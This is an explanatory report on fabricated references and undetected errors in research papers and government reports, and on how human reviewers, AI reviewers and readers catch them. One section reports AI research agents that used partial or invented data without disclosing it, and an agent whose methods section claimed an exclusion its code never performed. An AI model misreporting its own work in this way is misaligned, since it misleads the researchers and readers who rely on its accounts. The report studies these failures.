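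For the second measure, Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and compared them with the versions later published in journals. Of the nonexistent references in the preprints, 85.3% remained in the published versions. Reviewers cannot be credited with removing all of the other 14.7%, because authors, editors and copy editors also revise reference lists.

However, the researchers could trace only papers that a journal published. If a journal rejected a preprint and no other journal took it, its fake references never reached the published literature, and the 85.3% leaves them out. Suppose that journals eventually publish papers containing 70% of the nonexistent references in preprints. The share that reaches a journal is then

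0.70 × 0.853 ≈ 60%.

The 70% is invented, and the real figure is unknown. Rejection is still a poor way to catch a fake reference that reviewers never noticed, because the author can send the same list to another journal. The 85.3% could also be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references are real works that databases lack. Authors have no reason to remove those, so they raise the survival rate if the calculation does not fully exclude them.

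Better journals offer only limited protection against nonexistent references. The top tenth of PMC journals by scientific impact had markedly lower rates than the others, and the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones. Among the rest, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear relation to impact.

### The NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL findings

Many AI researchers first paid attention to false references in January 2026, after GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 false references in 53 papers, each of which at least three reviewers had passed. A month earlier, the company had found 50 false references in papers under review at ICLR, another AI conference, which then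 hired it to check future submissions.

GPTZero gains from making the problem look large, but anyone can look up the references it listed. A staff member checked every one because the software also flags real works that are not online. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 66 of the 100 references as wholly invented and 27 as mainly a mixture of real and false details. Some included a working link or a valid arXiv number that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who followed it without reading the page would have noticed nothing wrong.

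Ansari argues that reviewers missed the fakes because such combinations of details look convincing. That may be true of some, but anyone who read the others would have seen they were fake. One lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", another as "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", and several have arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX". Probably no reviewer read those lines. If so, training reviewers to recognize fakes would help much less than getting someone to read the reference list. NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, but that instruction alone was not enough.

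Conferences on language processing had the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one nonexistent reference. Most were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

The organizers of ACL 2026 responded much more severely than those of NeurIPS. During final checks on papers they had already accepted, they ran an automated search for false references, and senior members of the program committee reviewed every flag. ACL announced that over 100 papers cited nonexistent literature and that it was rejecting them all. The rejected papers had to go through the normal submission process again.

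ACL also said that reviewers had identified "many" nonexistent references earlier, and that the organizers had rejected those submissions. It gave no number, so the share of fake references that reviewers catch is unknown. *HalluCitation Matters* calls for conferences to publish their reviews and rejected papers, because researchers can't fully analyze how reviewers perform without them.

### Automated checks at four cents a paper

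*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, July 2026) examined accepted papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML and the security conference USENIX Security. It counted a reference as false only if the work did not exist or its list of authors was substantially wrong, so a wrong year or venue did not count. The rate was usually below 1% of references, but about one in 20 of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security had at least two references that were likely false. Some award-winning papers also had likely false references.

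GPTZero listed false references in only about one NeurIPS paper in 90, and most of those papers had one or two. The difference may be partly because GPTZero published only references that a person had confirmed as false, while Russinovich and colleagues counted references that their software rated as likely fakes. The number of fakes that reviewers missed is quite uncertain even for a single conference.

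Russinovich's *RefChecker* describes software that first looks for each reference in five databases. It flags references it cannot find, those that list three or more authors but have fewer than 60% of them matching, and those whose link or identifier leads to a different paper. An AI model then searches the web for the flagged references. If the model finds what seems to be the right work, the software compares the title, authors and year again before clearing the reference.

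One large scan cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, NeurIPS could have checked the references in all 21,575 of its 2025 submissions for about $860. Checking them by hand would take one person more than 14,000 hours, assuming 40 references per paper and a minute per reference.

People still have to check the flagged references, which can take far more work than the scan. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references out of 2.2 million, and 16 researchers spent about a month checking them. Only 739, or 29%, were invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, also reports that most suspicious references were database mismatches or ordinary irregularities, though 30 in 14 papers were fabricated. At the SIGCSE TS 2026 conference, 2.3% of papers had at least one fabricated reference.

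General-purpose chatbots can be much worse at checking references. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that in one test, commercial models such as GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, wrongly flagged nearly half of all real citations. CiteAudit, a specialized tool in the same test, was 97.2% accurate and checked ten references in about two seconds.

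A conference can run a specialized tool once on each submission and send any references it flags to the authors, who know best where they came from. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents strongly supported automated checks at submission and 3% opposed them.

### Whether a false reference discredits the paper

After GPTZero's scan, the NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. At least one paper fits this description. *AutoSciDACT* told GPTZero that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference, and supplied the intended source, a real 2021 paper.

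In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) argues that conferences should treat invented references as seriously as invented experimental results, because authors cite earlier work as evidence for their claims. In her view, authors who use AI for citations without checking the output either don't understand its errors or don't prioritize accuracy, and AI researchers can rarely claim ignorance. She doesn't much mind whether NeurIPS retracts or corrects the 2025 papers, but she thinks its statement encourages authors to keep taking chances.

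Her own example shows how this can happen to people who have read their sources. Just before a deadline, a friend asked a model to fix the formatting of a complete and correct list of references. The model added a nonexistent paper, with the friend and some renowned researchers as its authors. The friend submitted the list without rereading it, but had not made up any evidence.

The board and Jessica are largely answering different questions. A proof or an experiment can be correct whatever the reference list contains, so the board is right that one fake reference does not refute a paper. But readers can't repeat most experiments and have to rely on the authors' care, and a fake reference is evidence of how careful they were. Suppose that 200 papers in 1,000 have authors who don't check what AI writes for them, and that 10% of those papers contain a fake reference, compared with 0.5% of the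 other 800.

| | Authors don't check AI output | Authors check it | Share whose authors don't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a fake reference | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| Papers without one | 180 | 796 | 18% |

With these invented numbers, a fake reference raises the chance that the authors were careless from 20% to 83%, which is a good reason to examine the rest of the paper. Finding none lowers the chance only to 18%, so a clean list is hardly reassuring. Zhao and colleagues found that rejected arXiv manuscripts contain more fake references, which is consistent with a link to other faults but does not establish how strong the link is.

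Automated checks could weaken this evidence. If authors run the software and correct their reference lists before submitting, the 20 papers in the table will look like the other 180, and any errors in their methods or data will remain. Conferences could keep some of the benefit by reading flagged submissions more closely instead of only asking for a corrected list. Publishers have handled papers already in print in very different ways.

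### How fake references enter search engines

Once a paper containing a fake reference is online, search engines may index the reference as if it were a real work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles in Google Scholar that they could not link to any real publication but that other papers already cited. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in references from all four archives.

Xu and colleagues describe an earlier example from a 2024 security paper, which cited a 2018 article on detecting tampered hardware. They found no copy of the article, and the journal's archive did not contain it, but Google Scholar had records of other papers citing it. A person who searched for the title would have found an entry and might have concluded that the article existed. Xu and colleagues suspect that such references sometimes point to internal or restricted documents.

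Authors then copy references from one another. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they mainly get references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and 41.5% of authors paste formatted references without checking them. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper, *AugMix*, in 16 conference papers. The likely source was the "cite" button on OpenReview, which conferences use to manage peer review. An invented reference could spread the same way, and each paper that repeated it would make it look better established, much as court filings did for *Marriage of Twigg*.

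AI models may also learn fake references from the papers they train on, but this is harder to demonstrate. One of the NeurIPS fakes, "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in the first version of a preprint, and Ansari suggests that a model learned it from there. But the preprint appears to be an early draft of the NeurIPS paper, since both describe a method called NFL-BA, so the authors probably just carried the reference over. They corrected it in later versions of the preprint but not in the conference paper.

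These entries make simple lookups less reliable, because checkers who accept any entry as proof will all miss the same fakes. They also affect Zhao and colleagues' count, because the team accepted a title if several papers cited it. RefChecker's web search is stricter, requiring the AI model to find a page devoted to the work itself, not just a mention in another paper's reference list.

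## Mistakes of method, data and calculation in research papers

A reviewer can look up a reference in a minute, but has to redo part of the work to find a mistake in a method or a calculation. They can rederive a proof from the paper itself, but to check a statistical result they usually need the data and the code, which many reviewers never see. Reviewers also have little time. In a trial at the medical journal BMJ, they spent an average of just under two hours on a manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

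### How many planted errors human reviewers find

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from trials in which medical editors deliberately added errors to papers. In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to the number of errors they found.

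A larger trial gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers and sent them to 607 BMJ reviewers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

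Reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper found it, compared with less than 40% of the others. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall, so a favorable review may only mean the reviewer missed the problems.

ASAPbio reports that reviewers trained through a workshop or a self-taught package found significantly more major errors than untrained reviewers, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

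Three reviewers who each caught a random 30% of the errors would together catch 66%, but shared misses probably make the real figure lower.

These trials predate AI-written papers, but they are still the best baseline for human reviewers. They probably overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes in data or code, because the planted errors were all visible in the manuscript.

### Mistakes that survived review in AI research

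*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. It counted only objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. It did not count choices of experimental design, which made up many of the problems that the BMJ trials tested.

One copy of the model flagged possible mistakes and a second tried to remove false alarms. An average of 4.7 flags per paper remained, and 99% of papers had at least one. The researchers then checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They judged 86 of these substantive, meaning the mistake could change a result or mislead a typical reader. In one paper, a faulty probability argument invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Most of the others were minor, such as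 a paper that gave 500 optimization steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

To see how much the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the average paper would contain

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes.

This is a rough estimate, partly because the 60 papers all came from those the checker had flagged for a potentially substantive mistake. Like the audits of medical citations, it does not show how often peer review catches mistakes.

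The number of flags has risen over time.

| Venue | Earlier average per paper | 2025 average per paper |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 |

The rise also appeared when the researchers checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, so longer appendices do not fully explain it. AI-assisted writing could have contributed, but the study did not compare papers written with and without AI. Authors may also be more rushed, and reviewers have far more papers to read. ICLR received 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 19,619 for 2026.

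### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

In an early test, language models found the planted error in seven of 13 computer science papers, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Later tests have been much larger, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the errors.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, asked AI models to list the main claims of papers from the machine learning conference ICML, then to rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. They discarded any error that the model that wrote it rated too easy or could find by itself. Only about 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every step. The final test had 713 altered papers with one error each. GPT-5, the best of five models, found 39% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper, and 9% when it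 could name only one. Catch rates would probably be higher for ordinary mistakes, because a strong model had already failed to find the errors in this test.

Tests from 2026 used newer models and mostly gave higher catch rates. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers in eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. The best system, which ran GPT-5.5 on one passage at a time while keeping a summary of the rest, caught 72% of them. It found 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to equations. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71.

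Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints to test AI reviewers. Their own system, Skepthical, did best on astrophysics, while GPT-5.5 with long instructions did best on machine learning.

| Test | Checker | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 BMJ trial | Human reviewers (median) | 8 in one paper | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | Human reviewers (average) | 9 major errors in each of three papers | 29–33% |
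| Xi and colleagues | Best of five models | 713, filtered to be hard | 39% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 checker | 90 | 60% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Best system on 24 papers | Several in each paper | 72% |
| Litvak | Best system | 100 in ten papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Best of twelve systems | 357 in 30 papers | 71% (astrophysics), 81% (machine learning) |

AI reviewers may well find more errors than a typical human reviewer, but we can't tell from the table how many more. None of these tests gave the same altered papers to both people and AI systems. The human figures are for typical reviewers, whereas most of the AI figures are for the best system in each test. A person who has found one fatal flaw also has little reason to list the others. AI models planted most of the errors in the newer tests, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that other AI models may notice such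 errors easily.

A model did not always redo calculations, even when it had the tools to do so. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code the tools to run programs and download papers. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote no programs and found 29% of the astrophysics errors. Given long instructions, it wrote 21 programs to check the papers' numbers and found 61% of all errors, including 91% of the numerical ones. It still did not download any of the cited papers.

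### False alarms and what AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers write many comments. In Litvak's test, the system that caught 71 errors made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right. An editor who spent five minutes on each comment would need more than four hours per paper, about twice as long as the BMJ's reviewers spent on a whole review.

Many of those comments could be useful, since papers do contain mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One expert confirmed that an AI reviewer had found numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value.

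A comment's reliability depends on its subject. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their systems on unaltered papers and found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. But when the stronger systems flagged mathematics, they were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These false alarms can also take a lot of work to rule out, because checking one can mean redoing the derivation.

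Combining systems helps, because they miss different errors. Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration (a plan that researchers file before a study) and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that information, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system pointed out that it was missing. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for missing controls, so high catch rates in tests like theirs are little evidence that systems catch omissions.

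Human reviewers can catch some problems that AI reviewers miss. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two on 70 conference papers and found that people wrote 80% of the comments about novelty and other issues affecting the whole paper, although they wrote only 39% of all comments. The AI systems focused more on particular claims, experiments and formulas.

### Mistakes in analyses that AI systems run

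When an AI system also runs the analysis, the paper may describe work that the system did not do. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They invented a classification task so that the systems could not have seen it before, then secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a system that used the data properly should reach at most about 80% or 70% accuracy.

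Each system did the task 20 times. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run and made up a dataset in another, and it disclosed neither in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five runs, three of which reported 100% accuracy, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. A reviewer who didn't know about the wrong labels could have taken the perfect scores for good results.

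Numerical errors seem to be much more common with some systems than with others. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which four of seven AI-written manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked 618 numbers in five newer AI-written papers and found one wrong. The more common fault in those five papers, occurring once or twice in each, was a claim about a wider class of methods or settings than the experiments had covered. A reviewer can find such a claim without the data, by comparing the conclusions with the experiments.

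A number can match the program's output and still be wrong because the analysis was flawed. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports that one data analysis agent gave plausible but incorrect answers with no sign of trouble on 405 of 1,054 tasks (38%). A system with additional checks during the analysis did so on 289 (27%). In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a test of models preparing survey data, the worst model's programs ran without warnings and produced data that looked well formed. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the errors. The best model's data gave the same results as the correct data in all six regressions the researchers ran.

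Luo and colleagues also measured how much an auditor can learn from the paper alone. They assembled a set of research projects, half of them with a flaw such as training on the test data or reporting only the most favorable results, and asked an AI model to identify the flawed ones. The model was right 51% of the time with just the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the code and logs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* gives newer figures of 54% and 82%.

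Even with access to the code and logs, the auditor in the 2025 test caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in 20 were flawed, about 12% of the auditor's flags would be correct.

There is little direct evidence on whether human reviewers notice these mistakes. AI-generated papers, some with considerable human help, have passed peer review at ICLR workshops and at ACL, but acceptance does not reveal which errors the reviewers saw. The closest experiment is probably one in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which planted errors in an agent-written paper and asked machine learning researchers with access to the paper's code to find them. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't measure how often people notice the ones that agents make themselves.

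For now, any estimate has to rely on the BMJ trials, in which reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors that were visible in human-written papers. Reviewers would presumably miss nearly all major errors that leave no evidence in the paper.

### A filtering mistake that leaves no trace in the paper

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent says it excluded certain accounts, although its query included them. The same thing could easily happen in a research paper. The following example is invented.

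A hospital asks an AI agent whether patients recover more often in a new physiotherapy program than with usual care. The records include 200 patients from an earlier pilot, whom doctors had chosen because they seemed likely to do well. The hospital tells the agent to exclude them. The agent writes a filter to remove every record marked "pilot", but the data file spells it "Pilot", with a capital P, so the filter removes nobody. The code runs without a warning.

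| Analysis | Recovered in the program | Recovered with usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, without the pilot | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | None |
| Faulty, with the pilot | 360 of 600 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 10 percentage points |

If the program had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large only about twice in 1,000 studies, so the result looks convincing. The agent then writes in the methods section that it excluded pilot patients, because that was its instruction. All the percentages match the numbers in the paper, and the text is consistent throughout.

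| Checker | Could they find the mistake? |
|---|---|
| Human or AI reviewer with only the paper | Only by asking how many patients the exclusion removed |
| Reviewer with the code but not the data | Probably not, because the filter looks right |
| Someone who reruns the agent's code on the data | Not from the result, which comes out the same |
| Auditor with the agent's logs | Yes, if the logs give the number of patients before and after the filter |
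| Analyst who writes a new program from the original records | Very likely, because the difference disappears |
| Researcher who repeats the study with new patients | They would probably find no benefit, but not learn why |

Rerunning the code confirms that it produces the published number, but to find the mistake, someone has to check the filter against the data or do the analysis independently. The simplest check is to count the patients before and after each exclusion. A journal could require papers to report those counts, and the hospital could set its software to stop whenever an exclusion removes nobody.

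Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the code and complete logs for research done by AI systems. In this example, that would help only if the agent had recorded the counts and somebody read them.

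## Readers, journalists and retractions after publication

After publication, a work can reach people no editor would have thought to ask for a review, including those it cites. A researcher named as the author in an invented reference knows they never wrote the cited work, while a reviewer would have to look it up.

### When a false reference names a real person

AI models often build invented references from real parts. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, analyze one that listed three researchers who had published together, a real journal, and a title that reused words from their earlier papers. Because the names are real, a researcher named in such a reference can recognize it as false without looking anything up.

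Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, but he did not recognize the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) did not lead to the preprint. In January 2026 he reported it on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, and in March the journal corrected it. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a chatbot had suggested the faulty citation and that the error did not affect the conclusions.

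The alert probably reached Cabanac only because the title was close to a real one. Google Scholar would be less likely to link a wholly invented title to anyone's work.

After readers find an error, the journal still has to correct it. In November 2025, a pharmacy journal published a paper that credited a nonexistent *Nature* article to Ivan Oransky, who cofounded the retraction news site Retraction Watch. The paper criticized PubPeer, whose users soon flagged five of the paper's references as apparently nonexistent. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*, the journal had not updated the paper a year later.

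### The Deloitte report

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 237-page report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which paid A$440,000 for it. The report examined the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Emails the department later released show that its staff checked the footnotes before publication. They found broken links in 11 footnotes and three problems with page numbers, but didn't question whether any of the sources existed.

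Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report in early August. It credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed outside her field. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he knew at once it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025) describes him knocking on colleagues' doors to ask whether the titles were theirs. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the press.

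On 22 August, a reporter from the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four sources. Crawford had confirmed that two books under her name did not exist, and an article by another academic could not be found. The fourth source was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to support a recommendation about system design, but the reporter wrote that Carney had argued in it against the kind of approach Deloitte was defending.

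Deloitte replied the same day. It admitted errors in the references but called the conflict with Carney's article "largely academic" and misguided. It also explained why the article was compatible with Deloitte's recommendation. As in court cases, an author can defend using a real source but not an invented one.

The invented book title led people to a more serious error, which the reporter asked about five days later. The report quoted a federal judge on a point of law, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and the quotation appeared nowhere in the order. Rudge thought this mattered more than the academic references, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was following the law.

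In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had given AI tools a full list of sources and asked them to complete and format the citations. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some of the errors, but not all. DEWR's files contain a check of each reference, made after the story broke, which marks several more sources as impossible to find and one as having mixed-up author names.

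Deloitte (2025) apologized in October and admitted that its staff had not followed its review processes. It repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of the price, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. DEWR published a corrected version of the report on 3 October. It replaced that version in February 2026 after people identified further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

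### The US "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025, a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released a report on children's health with more than 500 references. A week later, NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* that seven of the cited studies appeared not to exist. Its reporters had searched for the titles, checked the journal issues and contacted the people named as authors.

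The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was surprised to hear that she had supposedly written a paper on adolescent anxiety. Harold Farber, a lung specialist, denied writing a paper on asthma drugs that was attributed to him. He added that his real research covered one public insurance program in Texas, so it would not have supported the report's claim about the whole country either.

The reporters also contacted researchers whose real studies the report cited, which exposed errors that looking up titles would have missed. The report cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone works at least as well as medication. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, said it had not included therapy. Mariana Figueiro said the report had used her study as evidence about children's sleep, although the participants were college students. Researchers can recognize such errors in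 citations of their own work much faster than someone who has to read the study first, but only if someone shows them the passage.

Peter Lurie, who runs a consumer health organization, noticed without a reporter's prompting that the White House's MAHA Report linked to one of his group's fact sheets but credited it to two government departments. He asked his staff to investigate. The Washington Post's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI* describes his discovery and also reports at least 21 dead links and several web addresses containing "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT sometimes leaves in its output.

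The White House blamed "formatting issues" and began replacing the nonexistent references within hours. According to The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, officials at first noted their changes in the document, then made more without noting them, and introduced new errors. Meanwhile the *New York Times* had found two more nonexistent papers.

### Who notices

Cabanac noticed the reference to himself, but Keyes learned about hers from a reporter, and Rudge raised the alarm about Crawford's books. People named in false references may be more useful for confirming an error than for discovering it. A reporter who can't find a paper has reason to suspect that it doesn't exist, and a denial from its supposed author makes that almost certain.

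Some people who found fake references had no connection to the people named in them. A colleague who could not find two references in an article about bowel surgery asked Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, for help. Waite checked the journal issues cited and found different articles there. She then searched for all 14 references and found that 12 did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds 'preposterous number' of fake references in paper from Springer Nature* (2026). Erja Moore, an independent researcher, found invented references in an ethics journal's article on whistleblowing because she wanted to read them, according to Retraction Watch's *Medical journal publishes a letter on AI with a fake reference*.

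Michał Wójcik, who recently finished a PhD in neuroscience, uses software to screen references from a large database for identifiers that lead nowhere or to the wrong paper. Naddaf and Quill report that he has checked and posted more than 500 papers on PubPeer.

These people had expertise, a personal stake or a habit of checking, and most readers of a report have none of these. Rudge knew what his colleagues had written, Cabanac and Lurie saw their own work garbled, and Waite tracks down articles for a living.

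The number of readers therefore matters a great deal. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing an invented reference and reporting it, and that readers act independently. The chance that at least one of n readers does so is

1 − 0.999^n.

That is about 5% for a paper with 50 readers and 99% for a report with 5,000. Government reports also attract journalists and critics of the policy, who have more reason to look for errors.

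Even a prominent institution's report can go unchallenged for months if the right reader does not see it. In March 2025, the World Bank published a report on obesity in South Asia that contained at least 14 fake references. Muhammad Azam came across the report in a WhatsApp group for sports science researchers in Pakistan. The bank removed it for review only after journalists asked about it, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report 'removed for review' of nonexistent references* (December 2025).

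### An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers

All of these errors became public because somebody noticed them. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that did not depend on complaints. It covered about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026.

The papers contained 125.6 million references. According to HealthDay (2026), the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number that the biomedical database PubMed assigns to each article, and left out the other 23%. A reference counted as fabricated if its title was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, 2026).

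Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's figure of 4,406 appears to have two digits swapped. The table combines the published rates with a rough estimate of how many affected papers came out each year, assuming that the collection grew steadily.

| Published | Papers with a fabricated reference | Estimated number of papers |
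|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 280 |
| 2024 | About 1 in 1,800 (inferred from the total) | 430 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1,720 |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 380 |

At the time of the audit, publishers had acted on about 45 of the affected papers and had taken no action on the other 98.4%. Many publishers had not had much time to act. By the estimate above, three-quarters of the affected papers were less than 14 months old, and retractions usually take longer than that. However, even if all 45 were among the roughly 700 older papers, publishers would have acted on only about 6% of those.

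A reader may have noticed a fake reference and told nobody, or reported it to a journal that was still investigating, so the 98.4% is not the share of errors that readers missed.

The audit probably missed most fabricated references. A nonexistent article has no PubMed identifier, so the team could find a fake only if it carried a real article's identifier. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suspects that matching software adds many of these identifiers, and that the most blatant fakes are among the 23% that the team left out. This may well largely explain why Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biomedicine is so much higher.

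Naddaf and Quill also found a higher rate. *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI scanned about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, in all subjects. Journalists checked the 100 that the company's software rated most suspicious and confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65. That is about one publication in 62, or seven times the audit's rate for 2025. Some of the other 3,900 may also have contained invalid references.

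Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the audit gave too few details of its AI-assisted method, although the team had validated it on 500 records. Errors in the method could change the exact counts, but they would have to be very large to explain a rise of more than tenfold.

### What retraction notices record

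The Retraction Watch Database assigns reasons to each retracted paper it lists. One reason is "Computer-Aided Content or Computer-Generated Content", which can appear alongside others, such as the one for paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers). Topaz and colleagues want research-integrity databases to add a category for fabricated references. Without one, papers with invented references are hard to separate from those with other citation problems or other signs of computer use.

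*Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (2026) analyzed 3,974 retractions from the database. It counted a paper as AI-related if it had the computer-content code and the journal retracted it after October 2022. It reports a median delay of about 600 days from publication to retraction, but this is only a rough figure. Among universities where the code was one of the main reasons for retraction, the median delay for all retractions ranged from 575 to 1,238 days.

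The delay makes it hard to use the code to count ChatGPT's errors. A paper retracted in early 2023, 600 days after publication, came out in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The code must therefore also cover older software, such as programs that reword copied text to hide plagiarism.

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, examined 335 retracted papers about AI, whether or not AI had helped to write them. The median delay before retraction was 550 days. Most notices gave reasons such as compromised peer review or poor citations, often listing possible problems without specifying which applied. Only two notices mentioned that the authors had admitted using AI to prepare the article, and only one gave statistical errors as the reason. Mistakes in analysis are surely more common than that in published papers, so the notices are a poor guide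 to how often they occur.

Journals or outside auditors initiated 98% of these retractions, and authors initiated fewer than 2% on their own. These figures don't show who complained, because if a librarian reports a paper and an editor investigates and retracts it, the notice may credit only the editor. Neither study counts how many retractions began with a reader's complaint, so they don't allow a comparison of readers with editors or screening software.

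### Leftover text as evidence of AI use

Some authors paste a chatbot's output without removing text that gives it away, such as the phrase "as an AI language model" or the stray "oaicite" in the US health report. Readers can spot such text without knowing anything about the subject, and software can search millions of papers for it.

Older programs left different traces. To avoid detection, they replaced standard terms with odd synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Cabanac and two colleagues called these "tortured phrases" in the 2021 preprint that the dental paper later garbled.

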